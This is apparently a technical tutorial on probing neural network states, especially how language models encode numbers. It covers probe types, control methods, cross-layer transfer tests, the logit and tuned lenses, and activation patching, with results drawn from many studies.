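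Feature labels can also be misleading. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found features that were most active at a particular position in the line and less active on either side, but their automatically written labels often left out their role in counting. If a researcher suspects that a feature encodes a number, a plot of its activity against that number is a better guide than its label.

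## Reading the variable at one stage with a probe

After choosing a variable, a stage and a set of inputs, the researcher trains a probe. The probe's score depends on the network's states, but also on how the researcher splits the data and which kinds of encoding the probe can fit.

### Training and testing

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a language model encodes the numbers 0 to 99 at one layer. The researcher puts each number into 50 different sentences, runs the model on all 5,000 sentences, and saves the layer's state at the number's token. The researcher then fits the probe on some of these states and tests it on the rest.

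If the researcher splits the states at random, nearly every number appears in both parts. The probe can then learn to recognise each of the hundred numbers separately, and the test won't reveal this. A safer split also holds out whole values, for example by fitting the probe on 80 of the numbers and testing it on the other 20.

With the code that has one unit per value, a linear probe trained on a random split gives the unit for 37 a weight of 37, the unit for 38 a weight of 38 and so on, and its R² is 1. But if 37 is missing from the training data, its unit never comes on during training, and the probe can't learn a weight for it. The probe then gives the same answer for every held-out number, so its R² on those numbers is at best 0. If the number is encoded as a single magnitude, the probe passes both tests.

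Using only a few values makes the problem worse. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, recorded states for 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 in two models whose states have 4,096 entries. A linear probe has one weight per entry, so it had 4,096 weights to fit 26 numbers, and its R² was 1.0 at every layer. It could have fitted 26 random values equally well. Cacioli therefore could not use the probe's score to choose a layer, and checked the probe's direction in other ways, such as comparing the effect of changing the state along it with the effect of changing the state along ten random directions.

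Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, probed the vectors that models look up for the numbers 0 to 999, before any layer has acted on them. Each number has only one such vector, so every test was on numbers that were new to the probe. As a check, they confirmed that accuracy fell to zero on random vectors and when they shuffled which vector belonged to which number.

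Whether a probe works on new text also depends on the text surrounding the variable in its training examples. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on artificial arithmetic prompts with probes trained on ordinary text about subjects such as medicine and cooking. In Llama 3.2 1B, both worked on the kind of text they were trained on, but only the probes trained on ordinary text also worked on the arithmetic prompts.

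### Four kinds of probe

A **linear probe** multiplies each entry of the state *h* by a weight and adds a constant. Ridge regression is a common way to fit it, with a penalty strength λ that the researcher chooses:

$$\hat y = w^{\top}h + b, \qquad \min_{w,\,b}\ \sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

This probe can read the value whether it is encoded as a single magnitude, as separate digits or in binary, because in each case the value is a weighted sum of parts of the state. It also does well on overlapping units.

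A **logistic probe** predicts a category, such as the last digit. It computes one weighted sum per category and turns these into probabilities:

$$p(k \mid h) = \frac{e^{\,w_k^{\top}h + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{\,w_j^{\top}h + b_j}}$$

A logistic probe works when the states for each category lie in their own region, with flat boundaries between regions. On a circle with a period of 10, the ten last digits sit at the corners of a decagon, so the probe can distinguish them. It can't do so when the numbers lie along a single line, because numbers with other last digits fall between 7, 17 and 27.

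Raw accuracy can mislead with categories. An accuracy of 55% is barely above chance for odd and even numbers but far above it for ten digits. Fu and colleagues therefore scored their probes with Cohen's kappa, which for *T* equally common categories is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/T}{1 - 1/T}$$

Their transformer's score of 85 out of 100 for the last digit corresponds to an accuracy of 86.5%.

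A **circular probe** predicts a point on a circle. The researcher chooses a period *T* and fits a matrix *P* with two rows, one for the cosine and one for the sine. A fixed formula then turns the point into a value:

$$Ph \approx \left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{T}\right), \qquad \hat t = \frac{T}{2\pi}\,\operatorname{angle}(Ph)$$

It is really two linear probes with an extra step, and it can only read a circle with the period that the researcher picked.

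Kadlčík and colleagues combined this idea with the logistic probe. An ordinary logistic probe with one category per number can't name a number that was missing from its training data. Their version describes every candidate number *n* by a fixed list $s_n$ of sines and cosines with many periods, and learns two matrices that compare this list with the state:

$$\text{score}(n) = (W_{\text{out}}\,s_n)^{\top}(W_{\text{in}}\,h)$$

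The probe predicts the number with the highest score. Because the sines and cosines come from a formula, the probe can also score numbers that were not in its training data. Replacing the sines and cosines with the binary digits of *n* gives a probe for a binary code.

The last kind is a **small neural network**, usually an MLP with one or two hidden layers. With one hidden layer, it computes

$$\hat y = w_2^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1h + b_1) + b_2$$

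where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With enough hidden units and training data, such a probe can approximate almost any rule, including the conversion from Gray code to a number. Its success therefore says little about which code the state uses.

A probe can score fairly well even when its form doesn't match the code. Suppose a state encodes the numbers 0 to 99 exactly, on one circle with a period of 10 and another with a period of 100. A linear probe for the number has an R² of 0.61, which could easily be mistaken for a noisy linear code. A mismatched probe can also miss a code entirely. If the state encodes the number as a single magnitude, a circular probe with a period of 10 has an R² below 0.01 for both the sine and the cosine.

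### Do language models encode numbers as lines or circles?

In 2024, two research groups used different probes on similar language models and reached different conclusions. In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) wrote 9,000 addition problems using numbers with 2 to 10 digits and ran them through two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral-7B. They trained linear probes on 80% of the problems and set aside 10% for testing. Because the numbers covered such a wide range, the probes predicted the base-2 logarithm of each number.

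R² was high at every layer, yet fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the true number. Both results are possible because the numbers span such a wide range. If the numbers of each length are spread evenly, a probe that recovers only the number of digits reaches an R² of 0.99. Even an R² of 0.999 leaves a typical error of about 20%.

Zhu and colleagues controlled for this by training probes to predict a random number with as many digits as the two in the problem. These probes did worse than the real ones, so the states contained more than the numbers' lengths. They also tried an MLP with 256 hidden units, which did not clearly outperform the linear probe, and concluded that the models encode numbers linearly or nearly so.

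To test whether Mistral-7B used this code, they added a vector along the probe's weights to the residual stream at layers 14 to 19. The model's answer went up in 73% of 1,000 problems. This shows that the direction affects the answer, but an increase of any size counted as a success. In one example, the answer to 2936 + 3519 went from 6455 to 12515.

Another of their experiments fits a linear code less well. They replaced the state at the last digit of 5678 with the state at the last digit of 9999. A probe could read the whole number 9999 from the new state, but the model answered as though only the last digit had changed, making the number 5679.

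*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) starts from the mistakes that models make. The sum of 132, 238, 324 and 139 is 833, and a model that gets it wrong is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834. On 5,000 problems with seven numbers to add, most of Llama 3 8B's errors were exact multiples of 10 or 100. If the model encoded a number as a single noisy magnitude, many answers would be off by 1 or 2.

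They also asked the model which of two numbers was larger, using pairs that differed in one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the units differed, 97% for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. A model that compared magnitudes should make many more errors comparing 121 with 122 than comparing 121 with 221.

Levy and Geva then trained a separate circular probe for each digit, using 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and testing on 200 others. They repeated this for bases 2 to 14. In base 10, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Accuracy in other bases was usually no more than 20%, although it was higher in base 5. A probe that placed the whole number on one large circle was right less than 1% of the time. The base-10 probes also worked to some extent on numbers written as words, with an accuracy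 of 68.6% at the best layer for "zero" to "fifty".

Levy and Geva's causal test moved Llama's state to the opposite side of one digit's circle, which should shift that digit by 5 and turn 375 into 325, for example. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A linear change aimed at a particular number succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circular code therefore has some effect on the output, but the low rate of exact successes means that other codes may also affect it. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may hold several codes at once, or that some information had already moved to other positions.

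Each group found the shape its probe could fit. The two findings are compatible because a state with thousands of entries can contain both a line and circles, as in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix. Later studies mostly support such a mixture. They find sinusoidal codes that give exact values across many models and layers, and Cacioli found that distances between states roughly follow the logarithm of the number.

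### Controls

**Shuffled labels.** The simplest control is to train the same probe on randomly shuffled labels. Any remaining accuracy must come from something other than the variable, such as one category being more common or a leak between training and test data. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels for an odd-or-even variable were right 50% of the time, while those trained on the real labels were right more than 99.9% of the time.

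But a full shuffle can hide a simpler explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

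**Control tasks.** A probe can pass the shuffled-label test even if it has only memorised a label for each word. A part-of-speech probe, for example, can learn each word's usual tag, and shuffling removes that regularity along with everything else. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) preserved the regularity by giving each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and using the same tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

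| Probe on the language model ELMo | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP gained 0.1 percentage points on the real task and over 20 on the meaningless one. It also oddly mistagged "Systems" in a company name as a plural proper noun. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined two clues, the final "s" and signs that the word was part of a name, instead of reading the part of speech from the state.

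Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only mean that the probe can identify words more easily there.

For numbers, a control task would give each number a random label. If the researcher has held out whole values, no probe can beat chance on this task, because the labels of the training numbers are unrelated to those of the held-out numbers. Control tasks are therefore most useful when the same values have to appear in both training and test data.

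*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags is due to the probe alone. Its probe got 74% of random tags right, which would have made it look unselective even though other tests suggested it was selective. A state that clearly identifies the word makes any tag for that word easier to learn, so accuracy on random tags depends on the state as well as the probe.

A researcher can probe an untrained network of the same design to see how much of the score comes from the input and the architecture, since random weights change how information is encoded but rarely destroy it. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) replaced all of ELMo's weights above its word vectors with random ones. A probe on the first random layer still got 95.7% of parts of speech right, compared with 97.8% for the trained model. Levy and Geva compared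 base 10 with other bases rather than with an untrained network.

**Description length.** Voita and Titov proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the network's states, but only the sender has the labels. The sender divides the labels into *m* batches and transmits the $n_1$ labels of the first batch in full, at a cost of $\log_2 K$ bits each if there are *K* categories. Both sides train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next batch. They then retrain it on everything sent so far and continue. The total number of bits is

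$$L = n_1\log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{m}\ \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{batch } b}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{b-1}(y_j \mid h_j)}$$

Here $q_{b-1}(y_j \mid h_j)$ is the probability that the probe assigns to the true label $y_j$ after training on all the batches before batch *b*. If the states have a simple relationship to the labels, the probe learns it early and the remaining batches add little to the total. If the probe has to learn a lookup table instead, it needs many more examples, so the total is higher.

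On ELMo's word vectors, accuracy was higher for Hewitt and Liang's random tags (96.3%) than for the real ones (93.7%). Description length ranked them correctly, at 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison with ten probe designs. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly for eight of them, while description length ranked them correctly for all ten. Description length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly. In the untrained-network test, where accuracy differed by 2.1 percentage points, it was 192 kilobits for the trained model and 294 for the random one.

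### Simple or powerful probes

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang prefer selective probes, which in their experiments were usually linear. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the most accurate probe available, however complex. They see probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a state *R* and a variable *T*. Any probe *q* gives a lower bound:

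$$I(T;R) \ \ge\ H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

$H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the variable before seeing the state, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the average negative log probability that the probe assigns to the true value. A better probe lowers $H_q(T \mid R)$ and so gives a tighter bound. On this view, limiting the probe only makes the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues also reject Hewitt and Liang's question of whether the state encodes the variable or the probe has learned the task, because in terms of information there is no difference.

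Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that their argument leaves little reason to probe a network if probing measures only information. By the data processing inequality, the states of a language model such as BERT can't contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. They conclude that the field needs a formal definition of how easy information is to extract. Xu and colleagues' usable information, from the same year, is one such definition.

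The two sides are answering different questions, because a powerful probe tests whether information is present and a simple one tests whether it is accessible in a particular form. Testing accessibility is usually more useful for tracing a code, since the input already determines whether the complete state contains the information. Linear access also matters for the network's own computation, because attention heads and MLPs begin by taking weighted sums of the residual stream.

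A powerful probe is useful when it is unclear whether the variable is present, for example at a single token position or after an ablation. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works and being cautious when an MLP succeeds where a linear probe fails. They cite a finding that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to implement a chosen algorithm.

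### When a probe fails

A low score means only that one kind of probe, with a certain amount of data, did not find the variable at one place, and the variable may still be there. Kadlčík and colleagues' sinusoidal probe read numbers almost perfectly from most models but did poorly on OLMo 2 32B, whose number vectors showed little of the wave pattern the probe relies on. Yet that model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so it must have some way of telling the numbers apart.

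Even a powerful probe can miss an encoding. Zhu and colleagues' MLP probe could in principle have learned to read digits from circles, but it had to learn this from 7,200 training problems and did no better than a linear probe. Levy and Geva built the circle into their probe and read exact numbers from Mistral 7B, one of the models Zhu and colleagues had used. The comparison isn't perfect, because Levy and Geva's numbers went up to only 2,000, while Zhu and colleagues' had as many as ten digits.

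A researcher can make a probe's failure more informative by first testing the probe on artificial states that contain the suspected code, with similar noise and a similar number of examples. If the probe can't find the code there, its failure on the network isn't evidence that the code is absent. It also helps to compare linear probes with more flexible ones. In one set of models in *Refit the Probe*, linear probes scored only 0.56 and 0.57 at two layers, and probes with a hidden layer scored 0.53 and 0.52, so the linear probe's limits were unlikely to be the cause of the poor scores.

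Some probe failures do reflect missing information. Zhu and colleagues trained probes for the second number in a problem at token positions before that number appears. These probes did about as well as probes for a random number of the same length, which is the correct result because the models read from left to right and had not yet seen the second number.

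## Comparing the code at different stages

Separate probes can score well at two stages that encode the variable quite differently. In the motor controller, linear probes decode the knob's position about equally well from ten bits and from a single averaged voltage, so comparing their scores doesn't show that the code has changed.

A more direct test is to train a probe at one stage and apply it at another without retraining. This requires the states at both stages to have the same number of entries. Transformer layers meet this requirement because they all read from and write to the same residual stream.

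### Training at one stage and testing at another

Suppose the state at each of four stages has two entries, which together hold the variable *x* and an unrelated quantity *z* with the same variance. A linear probe trained at any stage can decode *x* perfectly at that stage. Each cell of the table lists the correlation between a probe's predictions and *x* at stages 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Probe trained at | Stable code | Drifting code | Abrupt recoding |
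|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.87, 0.50, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Stage 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.87, 1, 0.87, 0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Stage 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50, 0.87, 1, 0.87 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Stage 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0.50, 0.87, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |

In the stable code, *x* always occupies the same entry. In the drifting code, the directions for *x* and *z* rotate by 30 degrees from each stage to the next, and the correlation is the cosine of the total rotation. In the abrupt recoding, *x* and *z* swap entries between stages 2 and 3, which splits the results into two blocks. A real network can change a code more thoroughly than this. Llama, for example, converts months into ordinary numbers to add them.

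*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports a table of this kind for probes that predict how strongly a language model prefers an option. A probe trained at any layer from 26 onwards worked well at the other layers in that range. Probes trained at early layers worked poorly at late layers, and vice versa.

Neuroscientists compare moments in time instead of layers and call the method cross-temporal decoding. In *Time-invariant working memory representations in the presence of code-morphing*, two monkeys had to remember where a target had appeared despite a distractor that flashed partway through the delay. The distractor changed the code in the lateral prefrontal cortex, but the researchers found a subspace in which the memory's code stayed stable.

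A code can also change while the relationships between its values stay the same. In *Stable and Dynamic Coding for Working Memory in Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, Spaak, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) recorded from four monkeys doing similar tasks. The pattern of activity for a memory changed as the animals saw the target, stored its location and responded, but the geometry of the patterns remained stable. A rotation has this effect because it changes the directions of the patterns but not the distances between them.

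### What a failed transfer can mean

A probe can fail at a new stage even if the code has barely changed. If a variable averages zero and the next stage doubles every state, the old probe's predictions are all twice as large as they should be. They still correlate perfectly with the variable, but R² falls from 1 to 0.

A change in noise can also make a probe fail to transfer. *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* points out that failed transfer implies a different format only if the noise is stable. For example, two entries might both hold the variable, with noise in only one. The probe then relies on the clean entry and fails if the noise later moves there.

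To distinguish these cases from a new code, a researcher can record both stages on the same inputs and fit a linear map from stage *j* back to stage *i*, without using any labels:

$$h_i \approx A\,h_j + c$$

The researcher then applies the probe from stage *i* to the mapped states, using inputs that were not used to fit the map. If a map that only rotates, reflects and uniformly rescales the states restores the probe's score, the code has kept its shape. If only a more general linear map works, the next stage has stretched or mixed the directions. If no linear map works, the change is nonlinear, or the variable is no longer encoded.

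In the invented table, a rotation or reflection would raise every number to 1. No linear map can do the same for the motor's Gray code, because weighted sums of the Gray bits recover only the top binary bit. A linear map may also work in only one direction. A weighted sum can turn ten binary bits into one voltage, but no linear map can recover the bits from the voltage.

Even if a linear map accurately predicts the code at one stage from the code at another, the network may have computed something between the two stages, because the map, like a linear probe, can do an addition itself.

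A map that fits the states more closely may be worse for the probe. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) fitted maps between six language models and used them to move probes from one model to another. Flexible maps reproduced the states better than rotations did, but probes worked less well through the flexible maps, which distorted the directions the probes needed. The probe's score on the mapped states is therefore more informative than the map's fit.

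The angle between the old and new directions can also be misleading. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) took probes for harmful requests from several models and applied them to later versions of those models. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC, the chance that they rank a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set. A turn does little harm to a probe if the states barely vary in the direction that the probe now picks up. In the invented example, if the standard deviation of *z* were a tenth of that of *x*, a turn of 60 degrees would reduce the correlation to 0.985 rather than 0.50.

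### Subspace angles and similarity scores

Many codes need more than one direction. A circle, for example, needs a plane. To compare two such subspaces, let the columns of $U$ and $V$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span them. The **subspace angles** $\theta_k$ come from the singular values $\sigma_k$ of $U^{\top}V$:

$$\cos\theta_k = \sigma_k(U^{\top}V)$$

The smallest angle between two subspaces is the angle between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace. The next is the angle between the closest pair perpendicular to those, and so on. In a residual stream with 4,096 entries, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, so even an angle of 60 degrees is much smaller than expected by chance.

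Two stages can encode the variable differently within the same subspace. In the invented example, all the states fill the same plane, so the angles between the subspaces are always zero, even where the probes fail completely.

Subspace angles require the entries at both stages to correspond, which they don't in two separately trained networks. **SVCCA**, which Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced, avoids this problem by describing each unit by its responses to a shared set of inputs. The method has two steps:

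1. At each stage, keep only the directions that explain most of the variance, usually 99%.
2. Find the weighted sum of the directions at one stage that correlates best with a weighted sum at the other. Repeat with new sums that are uncorrelated with those already found.

The score is the average of the correlations $\rho_k$:

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{\min(m_1, m_2)}\sum_k \rho_k$$

Here $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the numbers of directions being compared. The correlations are also cosines of angles between subspaces, but in a space with one axis per input instead of one per unit.

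Whole-stage scores like this can miss changes in how a single variable is encoded. The second step allows any weighted sums, so SVCCA gives a perfect score to every pair of stages in the invented table. The score also averages over everything in the state, so if a stage has 100 equally strong directions and the one that held a count now holds something unrelated, the score is still about 0.99. The first step may discard a variable that explains less than 1% of the variance. Researchers have applied SVCCA to counting errors in language models, but the score alone can't show what happened to the count.

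Another score, CKA, gives more weight to directions with more variance. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) found that CKA, unlike SVCCA, revealed consistent relationships between the layers of image networks trained from different random starts. But *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) points out that shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves CKA unchanged, even though it destroys the images' spatial structure.

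### Reading a stage in the output's own code

A language model already contains a reader for its last layer. The unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final state into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The **logit lens** applies this matrix to earlier states, as though the remaining layers did nothing. The **tuned lens** of Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, first applies a linear map and a shift fitted separately for each layer:

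$$\text{logit lens: } \operatorname{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U \qquad \text{tuned lens: } \operatorname{LayerNorm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U$$

LayerNorm is the model's own step for standardising the size of a state. Training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the lens's output matches the model's final predictions, not the correct answers, so it does not reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks.

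The logit lens often makes early layers look empty because they don't yet encode information the way the output does. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it produced no plausible predictions before layer 21, while the tuned lens did. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. The logit lens was also biased toward some tokens. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average prediction differed from the model's by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

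Belrose and colleagues also tested each layer's tuned lens on every other layer of Pythia 12B. Each lens usually worked almost as well on nearby layers as on its own, which suggests that the code for the next token changes gradually from layer to layer. But from about layer 5, a few entries of the state had very large values, and lenses transferred less well from layers with these large values to layers without them than in the other direction.

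The tuned lens can still miss information that a state contains, because it learns only to predict the next token. Štefánik and colleagues studied long numbers that Llama 3.2 1B splits into several tokens. A sinusoidal probe on the last token's state recovered the previous piece of the number with 99% accuracy. The tuned lens recovered pieces from at most two tokens back, and was right only about half the time.

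### The same number code across layers

Štefánik and colleagues also tested whether a model encodes an input number the same way at every layer. Their probe learns the frequency, phase and height of each of its waves. In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained at one middle layer accurately decoded new numbers at almost all other layers, near or far. It failed only at the first and last layers, where the number is spread over many more features. In six models, probes trained on all layers but one were close to 100% accurate on the omitted layer when that was a middle layer.

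The researchers attribute this consistency mainly to the residual stream, which carries the number forward from layer to layer. A stable code for an input therefore gives little evidence of what the layers compute from it.

Researchers trained a separate probe at each layer of Llama 3.2 3B to predict the correct answer to an arithmetic problem, then checked whether any layer's probe was right when the model was wrong.

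| | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers that were correct | 99.8% | 90.4% | 5.9% |
| When the model was wrong, at least one probe was right | 56.8% | 26.3% | 94.4% |
| When the model was right, no probe was right | 0.03% | 26.1% | 5.9% |

These figures suggest that the model sometimes computes an answer and then loses it. But there is a probe at every layer and a success at any one of them counts, so some successes may be due to chance. The probes also missed about a quarter of the products that the model got right, so they can't detect everything the model uses.

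The probes helped locate errors. In more than 10% of divisions, the answer was readable just before layer 5 but not after it. The researchers picked three suspect layers for multiplication and three for division, and tried removing one at a time. Removing any of the three division layers cut errors by 27 to 64%, but removing only one of the three multiplication layers improved accuracy, from 90.4% to 92.9%. Removing a layer removes all of its effects, however, so these results don't show that damage to the number code caused the errors.

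Another test pushed a model's states towards the code for the correct answer. Across three models, this fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors. The code therefore affects the output, but the method only works if the correct answer is already known.

### The order in which parts of a sum appear

Probes at successive layers can also show when different quantities become readable. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Calculate: 66+75 = " and recorded the state at the last token after every layer. The model correctly answered 93.6% of additions with one- to six-digit numbers.

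| Quantity | Design | When it became readable |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the problem | Larger number first, smaller number first, or both the same | Early; peaks around layers 10 to 14 |
| Carries | Whether each column of a three-digit sum produces a carry | Rises from layer 14, near its maximum by layer 19 |
| Sum within a narrow range | Ten possible sums, such as 500 to 509 | Rises sharply at layers 16 to 19 |
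| Digits of the sum | Each digit of a three-digit answer | Levels off after about layer 28 |
| Correct next token | Ranked first by the logit lens | Layers 23 to 32, most often 29 |

The sum was readable several layers before the answer appeared in the logit lens. A researcher using only the logit lens could therefore conclude that the model computes the sum much later than it does.

Among the sums from 500 to 509, knowing the sum is the same as knowing its last digit, yet the probes for digits levelled off about nine layers later than the probes for the sum. The code for a digit may at first depend on the rest of the number, and only later become similar enough across all sums for one linear probe to read it.

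The recording position also affects the results. The two numbers start at earlier tokens, so a low score at layer 10 doesn't rule out relevant computation at other positions. Yan trained a new probe at every layer, so the curves show at which layers a quantity is readable but not whether its code stays the same between them. Yan acknowledges that the curves also don't show that the model uses the carries.

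One transfer test compared codes across operations instead of layers. Probes for the hundreds digit, trained on addition, reached about 90% accuracy on subtraction and 80% on multiplication, so the model seems to use similar codes for the results of all three operations.

### Written reasoning as a series of stages

When a language model writes out its reasoning, each new token adds another stage. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models have computed the answer before they start writing this reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT). A typical problem was "A=1+B, B=2+3; A=?", and three solved examples showed the models how to set out the steps.

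The researchers used 10,000 problems to train a separate linear probe for each variable at every token position and layer. They tested the probes on 2,000 other problems, and no calculation appeared in both sets. For Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe for A was 17.9% accurate before the reasoning began and at least 97.4% accurate afterwards. Accuracy before the reasoning was 17.8 or 17.9% for six of the nine models, which suggests that their probes had learned only to guess the most common answer.

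High accuracy late in the reasoning is unsurprising because the text eventually contains the answer, so the timing is more informative. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy for B first passed 90% at token 16 of the reasoning, immediately before the model wrote the value of B.

Some of the computation may happen before the reasoning begins. Probes for B at that stage were already 50.5% accurate in Qwen2.5-7B and 67.4% accurate in the 32-billion-parameter version. But replacing the smaller model's states there with states from another problem hardly changed the value it later wrote for B. Replacing states during the reasoning often changed the final answer, especially at the most recent relevant step.

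Kudo and colleagues also included calculations that the answer didn't require. The best probe for the result of one such calculation was 43.7% accurate before the reasoning and 23.7% afterwards, so the model probably never completed it. All of this evidence comes from short artificial problems. The researchers note that on easier tasks a model may not need written steps and may settle on an answer before writing any.

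### What survives into the output scores

The last stage before a language model's answer is its list of token scores. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how much of an image is still readable there. They showed three models pictures of coloured blocks, asked whether a particular object was present, and requested a one-word reply. Linear probes then tried to predict other facts about the picture. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B include the target object's colour and the number of other objects:

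| State given to the probe | Accuracy for colour | Average error in the count |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.12 | 2.00 |
| Best layer of the residual stream | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens scores for two tokens at every layer | 0.62 | 1.13 |
| Final scores for the top two tokens, "Yes" and "No" | 0.14 | 1.78 |
| As many top final scores as the model has layers | 0.84 | 1.51 |
| Fifteen times as many | 0.85 | 0.84 |

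The scores for "Yes" and "No" carry almost no information about the colour, but a few dozen scores carry nearly as much as the residual stream does. Predicting the count takes several hundred scores and is still less accurate. Fedzechkina and colleagues could also predict properties of the target that weren't mentioned in the question, such as its size.

Many companies let users see the 20 highest scores for each token. When the researchers hid all but these 20, accuracy for colour fell to between 0.37 and 0.48, still well above chance, while the average error in the count was at least 1.55.

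## Changing the encoded value and watching the output

To find out how a state affects the output, and not just what a probe can read from it, a researcher has to change the state, run the rest of the system, and compare the new output with the old one.

A small invented network shows how the methods differ. It adds two digits, *a* and *b*, and halfway through, its state has two entries:

$$h = a\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + b\,(0.8,\ -0.6)$$

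The state is (5.8, −0.6) for 3 + 5 and (6.4, 5.2) for 8 + 2. The directions for the two digits are perpendicular, but each entry depends on both digits. The remaining layers compute *a* + *b* from this state.

### Four ways to change a state

**Ablation** removes a state or part of one. If the researcher sets both entries to zero, the output for 3 + 5 falls from 8 to 0. Researchers often substitute the average state over many inputs instead, which here makes the output 9 for every problem. Either result shows that the output depends on something in the state, but doesn't identify what. Removing one transistor from a processor can likewise stop a video game from starting, even though the transistor has no particular connection to that game.

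**Activation patching** replaces a state with one from another run:

1. Run the network on the original input, 3 + 5, and note the output.
2. Run it on a second input, 8 + 2, and save the state at the chosen stage. Researchers call this the counterfactual input.
3. Run the original input again, overwrite the state at that stage with the saved one, and let the later layers continue.

The output changes from 8 to 10, so this state is enough to change the network's answer. But the result would be the same if the state held only the sum.

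**Steering** adds a chosen vector to the state. Adding 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the state for 3 + 5 raises the output to 10, so this direction can influence the answer. Many unrelated directions may also raise or lower an answer, so the evidence that this one encodes the variable is stronger if adding different multiples of (0.6, 0.8) changes the output by the predicted amount each time.

An **interchange intervention** is a patch whose result the researcher predicts from a hypothesised algorithm. If the state holds *a* separately from *b*, replacing only *a* with the 8 from another problem should turn 3 + 5 into 8 + 5 and give 13. Neither original problem has that answer, so the patch can't have produced it by copying a finished sum.

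### Replacing one variable

To replace only *a*, the researcher patches a subspace rather than the whole state. Let $h_o$ be the original state, $h_c$ the counterfactual state, and $R$ a matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The patched state is

$$h' = h_o + R\,(R^{\top}h_c - R^{\top}h_o)$$

Multiplying a state by $R^{\top}$ gives its coordinates within the subspace, and multiplying the difference between the two sets of coordinates by $R$ converts it back into a change in the state. The part of the state perpendicular to the subspace does not change.

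In the example, $R$ has one column, (0.6, 0.8). The coordinates are 8 for the counterfactual state and 3 for the original, so

$$h' = (5.8,\ -0.6) + 5\,(0.6,\ 0.8) = (8.8,\ 3.4)$$

The later layers turn this state into 13, as predicted. If the researcher had guessed that the first entry alone held *a* and patched along (1, 0), the output would have been 8.84.

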